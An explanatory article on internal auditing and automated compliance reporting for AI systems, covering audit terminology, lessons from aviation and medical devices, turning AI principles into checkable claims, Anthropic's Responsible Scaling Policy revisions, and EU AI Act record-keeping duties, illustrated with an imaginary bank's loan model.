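# Internal auditing and automated compliance reporting for AI systems

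## What an internal audit of an AI system is

In an internal audit of an AI system, employees of the company that builds the system check whether it, and the way it was made, meet the company's principles, its safety policies and the law. These employees do not answer to the development team. Automated compliance reporting uses software to produce the records and reports for such checks while developers build and run the system.

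Internal auditing as a profession goes back to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). Its use on AI is much more recent. The best-known proposal is a five-stage framework called SMACTR, which Raji, Smart and colleagues, a group mostly from Google, set out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020).

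### The basic terms

In this field, a model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and partly from hand-written rules. A bank that wants help with loan applications, for example, might gather records of past loans that show each applicant's income and debts and whether the borrower repaid. These records are the training data. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions of repayment fit the records well. Engineers usually compare several intermediate versions before choosing one.

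Deployment begins when people start using the model for real work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, counts use by a company's own staff as deployment. By that definition, the bank deploys its model on the day its loan officers first rely on a score, even if no customer ever uses the software.

Raji and colleagues quote the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, which defines a software audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to the applicable regulations, standards, plans and procedures. An audit therefore needs criteria and someone independent enough to judge the work against them. The bank's criteria might include the law on discrimination in lending and its own rule that a loan officer must review every refusal close to the cut-off score.

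That rule is an example of a control. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's standards, defines a control in its *Glossary Comparison* (2024) as any action by management, the board or others to manage risk and make it more likely that the organisation meets its objectives. A written control is not enough to show that it works in practice, so the auditor looks for evidence, meaning records that let someone else judge whether the control exists and works. Here the evidence would be log entries with the officer's name, the time of the review and the decision. If the bank also keeps the model version in use that day, the data behind it and the name of whoever approved the cut-off, it has an audit trail, and someone who was not involved could work out a year later why the bank refused a particular applicant a loan.

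Suppose the auditor pulls 200 borderline refusals and discovers that no officer ever opened 30 of them. The IIA would call this a finding, meaning a gap between the standard being audited against and what actually happens. The auditor then gives the board assurance about the control, which is a statement, backed by evidence, meant to give its readers justified confidence that the organisation manages its risks and follows its rules. Assurance can be partial, as in "The review works, except in the branches on the old software."

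### Why audit from inside, and what it costs

An external audit is done by people outside the organisation, as most early audits of AI systems were. Raji and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems and found large gaps in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. But Raji and colleagues saw two limits to external audits. Outside auditors tend to arrive after release, when the system has already affected people. They also see only the model's outputs, because companies commonly protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets.

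An outsider could test the loan model with pairs of made-up applications, identical except for the postcode, and might well find that it marks down some neighbourhoods, but could not tell why. An internal auditor can see in the training data that the bank hardly lent in those neighbourhoods during the years it covers. She can also read the minutes of the meeting at which the team rejected a fairer intermediate version because it was slightly less accurate. She can do this before the model scores its first real applicant, while the bank can still retrain it or drop the project at little expense.

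The access problem has only partly eased since 2020. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products. Developers who give assessors more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

Internal auditors have inside access because they work for the company they audit. Raji and colleagues concede that these auditors necessarily share an interest with the organisation, and that without care their audits can turn into reputation management. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), a study of the conditions for auditing AI, reports that external stakeholders and the general public do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, however useful they are to the company. Brundage and colleagues note that a company's statements about its own systems benefit from inside access but lack credibility,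 while third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but know too little to assess the risk.

This pressure is easier to see in aviation, where it is well documented. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees do oversight work on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. In 2021 the acting manager of the FAA's Boeing safety oversight office wrote that this arrangement gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Boeing then reorganised the unit. An expert panel later reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The resulting FAA report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could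 still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed.

These employees had authority from a regulator. An auditor inside an AI company normally doesn't, so there is little reason to expect her to be better protected. The IIA distinguishes objectivity, which is an unbiased state of mind, from independence, which is freedom from conditions that could impair unbiased work. A scrupulous auditor whose bonus depends on the head of lending is objective but not independent. The usual partial remedy is to have the audit department report to the board.

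Raji and colleagues argue that internal audit catches problems earlier and produces documents that an external auditor can use later. They do not propose it as a replacement for outside scrutiny.

### Where the practice comes from

Accountants had to audit opaque computer systems before AI auditors did. When companies began to automate their books in the 1950s, auditors kept their manual procedures and audited "around the computer", comparing input documents with output figures without examining the processing in between. This works only if the paper records exist and the people running the computer are honest. At the Equity Funding Corporation, managers booked false insurance policies for years before a whistleblower exposed them in 1973. Raji and colleagues credit that scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of the same decade with pushing companies to build controls into their accounting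 systems, which auditors then had to examine directly.

By the early 1980s, a bibliography from the GAO, the US government's audit office, described auditing around the computer as no longer viable in many cases. It added that many in the profession wanted auditors to join the development of new systems from the start, so that controls would be built in. The argument for internal AI audits is much the same.

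The U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* then linked the internal check to an external one. Under section 404, management must assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and the outside accounting firm must attest to that assessment, with exemptions for smaller and emerging companies. The outside firm can use management's assessment as a starting point, and its attestation means that others need not rely on management's word alone.

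Internal AI auditing borrows checklists and traceability from aerospace. Checklists make designers consider questions and failures they might otherwise skip. Raji and colleagues warn that engineers can fill them in blindly, and advise against yes/no questions because "describe how you assessed the risk" is harder to answer without thinking than "did you assess the risk?" Traceability means linking each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that fulfils it. Aerospace engineers also helped to spread failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a systematic table of what could go wrong.

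Commercial aviation has a very good safety record, with about one accident per two million flights according to a figure cited by Raji and colleagues, but this record does not guarantee safety. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Incident analyses found that Boeing had updated and deployed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and that pilots lacked the training to counter the errors.

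For medical devices, documenting the design process is a legal requirement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its first manufacturing-practice rule for devices in 1978 and added design controls in a 1996 revision that took effect in June 1997, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). Design controls are a documented method of ensuring that the finished device suits its intended use and that the maker has anticipated the risks. The maker keeps a design history file that records each step, from the first design inputs through review and testing to later changes.

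The intended use determines how strict the controls are. Among medical devices, a tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant is in the highest. Raji and colleagues observe that the same image-recognition algorithm could belong in either class, depending on whether its users look for cats or tumours.

In February 2026 the FDA replaced the old rule with one based on the international standard ISO 13485. According to the agency's questions and answers on the *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), its inspectors may now read a manufacturer's internal audit reports, which the old rule had exempted from inspection. The agency reasons that manufacturers already give these reports to other regulators. The change clearly benefits outsiders, but auditors who expect inspectors to read their reports may be tempted to write more guarded ones.

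### What AI development lacks

These older industries audit against written requirements and mostly develop products in stages, documenting each one. AI developers typically work in fast, repeated cycles and, as Raji and colleagues point out, often never write the requirements down. Nobody at the imaginary bank specified how the model should treat a self-employed applicant with two good years and one bad one. The model learned its answer from the training data, so the auditor has no requirement to trace it back to. Tracing the answer to particular data or weights is no easier, because engineers often cannot say where all of a large dataset came from or what a given weight means.

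The parts of an AI system also affect one another. An aircraft engineer can often replace one component and test that component again. But if the bank's engineers add records to correct the scores of self-employed applicants, the scores of salaried applicants may shift too, because the model learns from all the data together. Machine learning engineers call this "Change Anything Change Everything". An audit of last month's model therefore settles little about this month's. Major releases from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, come roughly every 110 days according to Gomez and colleagues, which leaves little time for a slow examination between releases.

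Auditing practice is also immature. Davis and colleagues list three conditions that aerospace audits meet: independent external auditors, a traceable process under a recognised standard, and evidence at the same level as the fault, so that a failure of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. They reviewed 58 publications on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and found large gaps against such expectations. In 65.5% of the publications, the writers only conceptualised or proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. The count covers only work published by the time the searches ended in November 2024.

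Internal audit is still possible under these conditions, but the auditor's job changes. Where documents are missing, Raji and colleagues expect the auditor to reconstruct them with the engineers, which would be an unusual way to start a financial audit.

### Audits and their neighbours

Internal audit most closely resembles quality assurance, and Raji and colleagues describe the goals of the two as similar. They differ mainly in the standard they apply. Quality engineers at the bank would check whether the model is accurate, fast and stable, but a model that meets all three criteria could still break the bank's promise of fair treatment, which is what an internal audit would check.

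An audit of an AI system draws on both evaluation and verification. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. If a bank's data scientists report that its loan model wrongly refuses 4% of good applicants, that figure is an evaluation result. The auditor wants to know who picked the test data, whether anyone ran other tests and left them out, and what the bank would have done if the figure had been 12%.

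An organisation that passes certification receives a certificate that it conforms to a published standard. The certificate is useful to customers, but it is easy to overestimate how much it covers. FDA inspectors, for example, do not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of an inspection. Gomez and colleagues found that security certificates and outside model evaluations at frontier AI developers support particular technical claims, but they found little evidence that anyone was checking the governance of the company as a whole.

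Papers differ in what they mean by "audit". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which presents a prototype method for outside assessors, uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for examinations of both the technology and the process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Raji and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to cover development from beginning to end. The broader sense suits internal work better, because an internal auditor's main contribution is a view of the process.

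### Automated compliance reporting

An annual audit is too infrequent for an AI system that changes every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and continuous automated monitoring of what changes fast, such as a system's configuration. Major releases and serious incidents would prompt fresh reviews. They also recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding expire automatically once those assumptions no longer hold.

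Software can do three separate jobs in an internal audit. It can collect evidence by logging each score the loan model produces, along with the model version and any review by an officer. It can test that evidence against rules, for instance with a nightly script that looks for borderline refusals with no logged review. It can also write up the results in a report for the auditor, the board or a regulator.

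Keeping the jobs separate is useful because they fail in different ways. If an engineer has switched off logging in one branch, the nightly script may find no violations there because it has no records to check. If an officer opens a file for two seconds and closes it, the script counts a review, although the rule was meant to ensure that somebody thought about the case. The report generator may then state that every borderline applicant received careful human consideration, when the log shows only that somebody opened the file.

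## Turning stated principles into claims that can be checked

Many organisations that build AI have published principles, but these are seldom precise enough for an auditor to use as criteria. For example, a bank may promise to treat loan applicants fairly without deciding which applicants it will compare, or how large a difference in refusal rates would break the promise. The bank can then claim to have kept its promise whatever the auditor finds in the lending records.

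### Why principles are not enough

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 public-private initiatives that had issued high-level ethical principles for AI. Raji and colleagues cite him but give the number as 63. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that such documents converge on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy, but differ on what these principles mean, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice.

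Mittelstadt thinks the agreement is worth little for that reason. Philosophers call fairness and dignity essentially contested concepts, meaning that reasonable people disagree about what they require. The disagreement shows only when someone applies the word to a particular system.

Medicine also works from a few broad principles, but he argues that they work better there because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient legal duties. Doctors are also subject to licensing boards, malpractice law and professional norms developed over centuries. They rarely reason directly from the principles. Instead, they follow hospital policies and precedents that others have worked out from the principles, tested and revised. AI developers had nothing comparable in 2019, and their companies' main duties were to shareholders.

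Publishing an ethics code does little by itself. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of the ACM, a professional body for computing, had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions. He also cites a meta-analysis in which codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since begun to require some developers to publish risk frameworks. This requirement supplies part of the missing accountability but does not settle what "fair" means.

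*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report led by Miles Brundage, examines how far developers can and do make verifiable claims about their systems, such as that a system is secure or preserves privacy, and how far other people can assess those claims. The report calls a developer trustworthy if it routinely provides enough evidence for its claims, but it describes this as only part of trustworthy development. A company could support every claim it makes without making any claims about the danger that most worries people.

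### How large the gap is

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the companies had kept them. The commitments contained no criteria for judging this, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers then separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024.

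Two readers using the same rubric initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

Companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The worst area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this area as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; the company scores it reports average about 17%.

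The study measures disclosure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so its scores do not prove whether a company kept its promises. A company could score zero on a commitment it kept, because only one of the eight was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, which identifies AI-made sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

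The Foundation Model Transparency Index is designed to score developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, on what they disclose about data, computing power, risks and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, covered 13 companies. Seven submitted their own transparency reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and the index team compiled reports for the other six.

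The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Stanford (2025) notes that the 2025 edition added indicators and made several old ones harder. The 18-point fall therefore does not show an equal fall in transparency. IBM scored 95, so a high score was possible under the harder criteria. A company could in principle also score well by candidly describing poor safety practices.

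The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring what companies do. An independent panel of experts grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers threats to humanity as a whole.

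Even so, ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. The institute also relies on a survey that companies fill in themselves, according to Cumming's account of the previous edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). The grades therefore reflect both what companies do and what they disclose, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely any model performs. An internal auditor, by contrast, can check the access logs to see who is able to copy the weights.

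### From principle to evidence

She still needs something to compare the logs with. Raji and colleagues propose that an audit treat failure to achieve a declared principle as the risk to analyse. Getting from there to evidence takes several more decisions, which the imaginary bank might record like this:

| Step | What the bank writes down |
|---|---|
| Principle | We treat applicants fairly. |
| Objective | People who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every neighbourhood. |
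| Risk | The model refuses good applicants more often in neighbourhoods where the bank seldom lent. |
| Control | The team tests every new version for this gap, and a named manager approves the result before loan officers use the model. |
| Measure | The difference between neighbourhoods in the share of good borrowers the model would refuse, using past loans kept out of training. |
| Threshold | Two percentage points. Above that, the version does not go into use. |
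| Evidence | The test data, the script, the result for each version and the dated approval. |

The second row does not follow automatically from the first. The bank could have aimed for equal approval rates everywhere, or for identical treatment of identical applications, and a model that passes one of these tests may fail another. Everyone at the bank may also endorse fairness without having agreed to the figure of two percentage points. Mittelstadt argues more generally that developers cannot deduce requirements from a principle alone, so each stage of the translation needs its own justification.

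The bank should therefore also record who chose the threshold and why. Otherwise the auditor can tell whether the team followed the rule, but has little basis for judging whether the rule was a good one. If the bank chose two points because every version so far had been under 1.8, the auditor should know that.

### A claim that somebody could find false

Suppose an AI developer states, "We test our models for dangerous capabilities before release." Almost nothing could make this statement false. It would be true even if the company ran one test on each model an hour before launch and didn't read the results.

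To make the claim checkable, the company has to specify which models it covers. Engineers often retrain a model after testing it or connect it to new tools, and a model that could not recall a dangerous recipe may find one with web search. The company also has to specify the tests and how hard testers will try to draw out the model's abilities, because weak testing can make a capable model look harmless. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

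"Release" is just as ambiguous, since it may or may not include use by the company's own staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers some internal use by requiring the company's risk reports to include any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The company should also decide which result would stop a release before it sees any scores, and it should name the person who signs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

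With invented numbers, the developer's claim might now read:

"The testing team runs version 4 of our biology tests on every new or retrained model before anyone else, including other staff, uses it. The tests are run with web search on and ten attempts per task. If the model completes more than 20% of the tasks, nobody outside the team may use it. The head of safety signs and dates the result."

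An auditor can check the claim by comparing the date of the signature with the first use in the logs. A single use by one engineer before that date makes the claim false. Even if the claim is true, a model scoring 19% may be unsafe, and the tests may not cover the right dangers.

The first version of Anthropic's policy set a three-month interval for evaluations, and in 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round three days late. That delay would not have broken a policy that called only for "regular" evaluations. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying that three had led to rushed work.

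Even a numerical threshold can leave unclear what it measures. In February 2026, Anthropic set a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or merely doubling researchers' productivity. In April, the company specified that it meant the rate of capability improvement.

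Whether the threshold applied to a model or to the company turned out to matter in November. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's published safety documentation for its newest model said that the model had not, in the company's view, met the threshold. A day later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. An auditor would have to determine which of them triggers the safeguards.

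### What a number leaves out

Critics object that turning an ethical value into a number loses what made it valuable. Andrew Selbst and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and Mittelstadt warns that people will oversimplify hard ethical debates to make the concepts computable.

In the bank's table, for example, the objective concerns everyone who would repay, but the measure covers only past borrowers, because the bank never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid. The measure also leaves out people who never applied because their local branch had closed, and it ignores whether refused applicants got an explanation they could understand. The bank could stay under two points and still treat people unfairly by most ordinary standards.

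Numerical targets can also misdirect effort. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, warns that staff who think a required safeguard is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose. He led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, so he has a stake in the argument, but auditors in any industry would recognise the behaviour.

The bank has a threshold whether or not it writes one down. A manager who approves a model with a three-point gap has decided that three points are tolerable, and if the bank never records that number, no applicant can dispute it. Mittelstadt's own argument supports this, since he holds that disagreements hidden by a word like "fairness" surface only once somebody translates it into practice. Readers could object to Anthropic's ambiguous threshold because the company had published it.

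The reply seems right about whether to declare a threshold. But declaring one doesn't improve a bad measure, and it works only for people who can see the number. If the bank keeps its two-point threshold in an internal file, its auditor can challenge it but its applicants can't. The objection is stronger when applied to how the auditor words her conclusion. She can defend the finding that "the gap was 1.4 points among past borrowers", but not the claim that "the model is fair".

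### When the company rewrites the standard

A company that writes its own standard can also change it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of capability, and it committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their deployment, if the safeguards were not ready.

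Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the company kept its existing safeguards. It moved more demanding ones, such as protecting weights from theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments.

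Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues in the policy that if one developer pauses and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that it was harder than expected to tell whether models had reached the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. The US federal government had not acted on safety as Anthropic had hoped. Some safeguards also looked impossible for any single company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report from the think tank RAND that calls the highest security standard "currently not possible".

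Karnofsky adds that declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a long pause, and that he felt this putting pressure on the company's risk assessments. A rule is a poor basis for an audit if an honest measurement could severely harm the company, because the people who take the measurement then have a strong incentive to skew it.

Many of the critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object that people had relied on it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with admitting the change openly but considers the change a broken promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argues that nobody has committed to a pause if they can change the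 commitment at any time.

Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he concedes that the company is responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. The second version had an escape clause saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz replies that the clause covered a rival going first, and that Anthropic is now willing to go first itself.

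Williams and Freund were opposed at first but ended up cautiously in favour, because they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic largely evaluates itself, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding transparency. By July, reviewers for the AI Safety Index were saying that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

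The rewrite changes what an auditor would count as a finding. In November, Anthropic said it had met the AI research threshold, which Williams and Freund describe as close to the highest one in the old policy. Karnofsky wrote that people generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that level, and that he saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a pause or something like it. Under version 3.0, meeting the same threshold calls for work on the roadmap's goals and, if the company redacts its risk report heavily, an outside review. An auditor in November could therefore have found Anthropic fully compliant, even though it would probably have had to halt under the old standard.

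The auditor has some protection because Anthropic's board must approve each change after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences. She can therefore judge conduct against the version in force at the time, and list separately what the company loosened, when, and the reason it gave. She will need to keep the list up to date, since Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July and plans a further framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

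On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost.

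Version 3.0 retained two conditional promises to delay, one for when Anthropic has a clear lead and one for when all its main competitors can show strong safety measures. If the company had kept releasing models, an auditor working from that text would have had to prove that one of those conditions held before calling the releases a breach.

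## What laws require companies to record and report

Laws give an auditor criteria that her employer cannot loosen, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its policy whenever its board approved the change. Legislators can still loosen the law, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed the part of its AI Act that matters most for internal audits.

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam marking, border control and credit scoring. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, or if it helps to keep such a product safe. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. The imaginary bank built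 its own loan model and uses it, so it is both provider and deployer.

### When the high-risk duties start

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than lawmakers expected.

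The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), which is easy to confuse with the dates for the high-risk obligations. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives August 2026 as the date when those obligations bind.

The delay also exempts more systems. A system already on the market or in service on the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if one unit was sold before that date. The bank can skip the high-risk paperwork if it starts using its loan model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, but a rival that starts in January 2028 must complete all of it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

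The bank's auditor will therefore want dated proof of the model's first use and a record of every design change since. She should also ask the bank to decide in writing, before December 2027, whether retraining the model on newer loans counts as a significant change.

### Articles 9 to 15

The core requirements for a high-risk system take up seven articles. The last column applies them to the bank.

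| Article | What the provider must do | What the bank's auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify, reduce and test for risks throughout the system's life | The list of risks, the measures against them and the thresholds chosen before testing |
| 10, data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | The origin of the loan records and the neighbourhoods they barely cover |
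| 11, technical documentation | Write a file that demonstrates compliance before launch and keep it current | The file, and the model version it describes |
| 12, logs | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Log entries for a sample of applications |
| 13, transparency | Give deployers instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | The guidance that loan officers received |
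| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system, and guard against over-reliance on it | Cases in which an officer overruled the score |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it | Test results for each version, including attempts to fool the model |

These articles contain almost no numbers. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy without defining it, so the provider has to decide how to measure accuracy and what level is enough, just as a company has to do with a vague principle. Article 9 does require the provider to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. The bank's limit of two percentage points would be one such threshold, but no authority will tell the bank before launch whether it is low enough.

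Testing for bias also raises a data protection problem. To find out whether the model treats ethnic groups differently, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers use such data for this purpose if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The bank must record why it needed the data, restrict access to them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A later auditor may be unable to rerun the test, so the bank needs to keep unusually good records of the original.

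### The technical file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine parts that the technical documentation must contain. They include the system's purpose and version, how the provider developed it, how accurate it is for particular groups, why the chosen performance measures suit it, what has changed over its life, and a plan for monitoring it after launch.

The part on development is the most useful to an auditor. The provider must explain its main design choices, the assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs it made to comply. The bank's decision to reject a fairer version of its model for a slightly more accurate one arguably belongs here. The file must also describe where the training data came from and include the test logs and test reports. The people responsible must date and sign each report, so an auditor who doubts a result knows whom to ask.

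Providers must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. Authorities can demand it, but the public has no general right to read it. The European Commission's *Recital 71* says the information should make it possible to assess the system's compliance and follow its performance after launch. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an online guide for companies, advises building the file from the team's working documents instead of writing it afterwards. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", which are firms that have just outgrown the small-business category.

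### Logs

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help people spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. But it specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

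The bank has to decide for itself what to log. It could log each score and the time but leave out the officer's review, and the system would still record events automatically. The log would then contain no evidence that the human-oversight control was carried out. An auditor should compare the log fields with the controls the bank relies on, because Article 12 does not specify which fields those controls need.

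Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The six-month minimum alone does not give an auditor a usable audit trail. If the bank deleted its logs after six months, an applicant who asked a year later why it had refused her might find that the record of her case was gone, even though the technical file was intact. Financial law often requires banks to keep records longer, while data protection law may limit how long they can keep them.

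### The quality management system

Documents about one model show little about how the company works, so the European Commission's *Article 17* requires a quality management system, a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for the whole process. Its 13 parts include procedures for handling changes to the AI system, a schedule of tests before, during and after development, data management, record-keeping, and a framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

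Article 17's list of 13 parts does not include internal audit. A provider could make the head of the development team responsible for most of them and still have a documented accountability framework. An audit department that reports to the board is one way to check whether the procedures work, but Article 17 lets providers decide whether to have one. Providers may also scale their effort to their size, as long as the level of protection does not fall.

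A financial institution that follows the EU's rules on its internal governance automatically meets most of Article 17, but it still needs the Act's procedures for risk management, post-launch monitoring and incident reporting. The imaginary bank's auditor could therefore start from the audits that the bank already carries out for its financial supervisor. She should check whether those audits ever covered the loan model, since a bank can govern its capital reserves very well while having little oversight of its software.

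After launch, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. A breach of the law on fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by the loan model could qualify. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues note that a single incident at a bank can trigger four reporting regimes, each with its own authority, form and deadline.

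### How a provider certifies itself

Before launching a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this assessment itself, under a procedure called "internal control". The term is largely unrelated to the individual safeguards that auditors call controls.

*Annex VI* requires three checks. The bank would first verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It would then examine the technical file to judge whether the loan model meets the core requirements. Finally, it would verify that the team designed and developed the model, and that the bank monitors it, as the file describes.

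That last check is the closest to an audit. It could reveal that the manager approved a version only after launch, which someone who read only the file would miss. But Annex VI does not require the checker to be independent of the development team, so the engineer who wrote the file can also check it. That would satisfy the wording of the Act, but it would not be an internal audit as the profession understands one.

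The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system's compliance. It keeps the declaration for ten years, puts the CE mark on the system, and registers most Annex III systems in an EU database. If the declaration proves wrong, the provider can be fined. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information.

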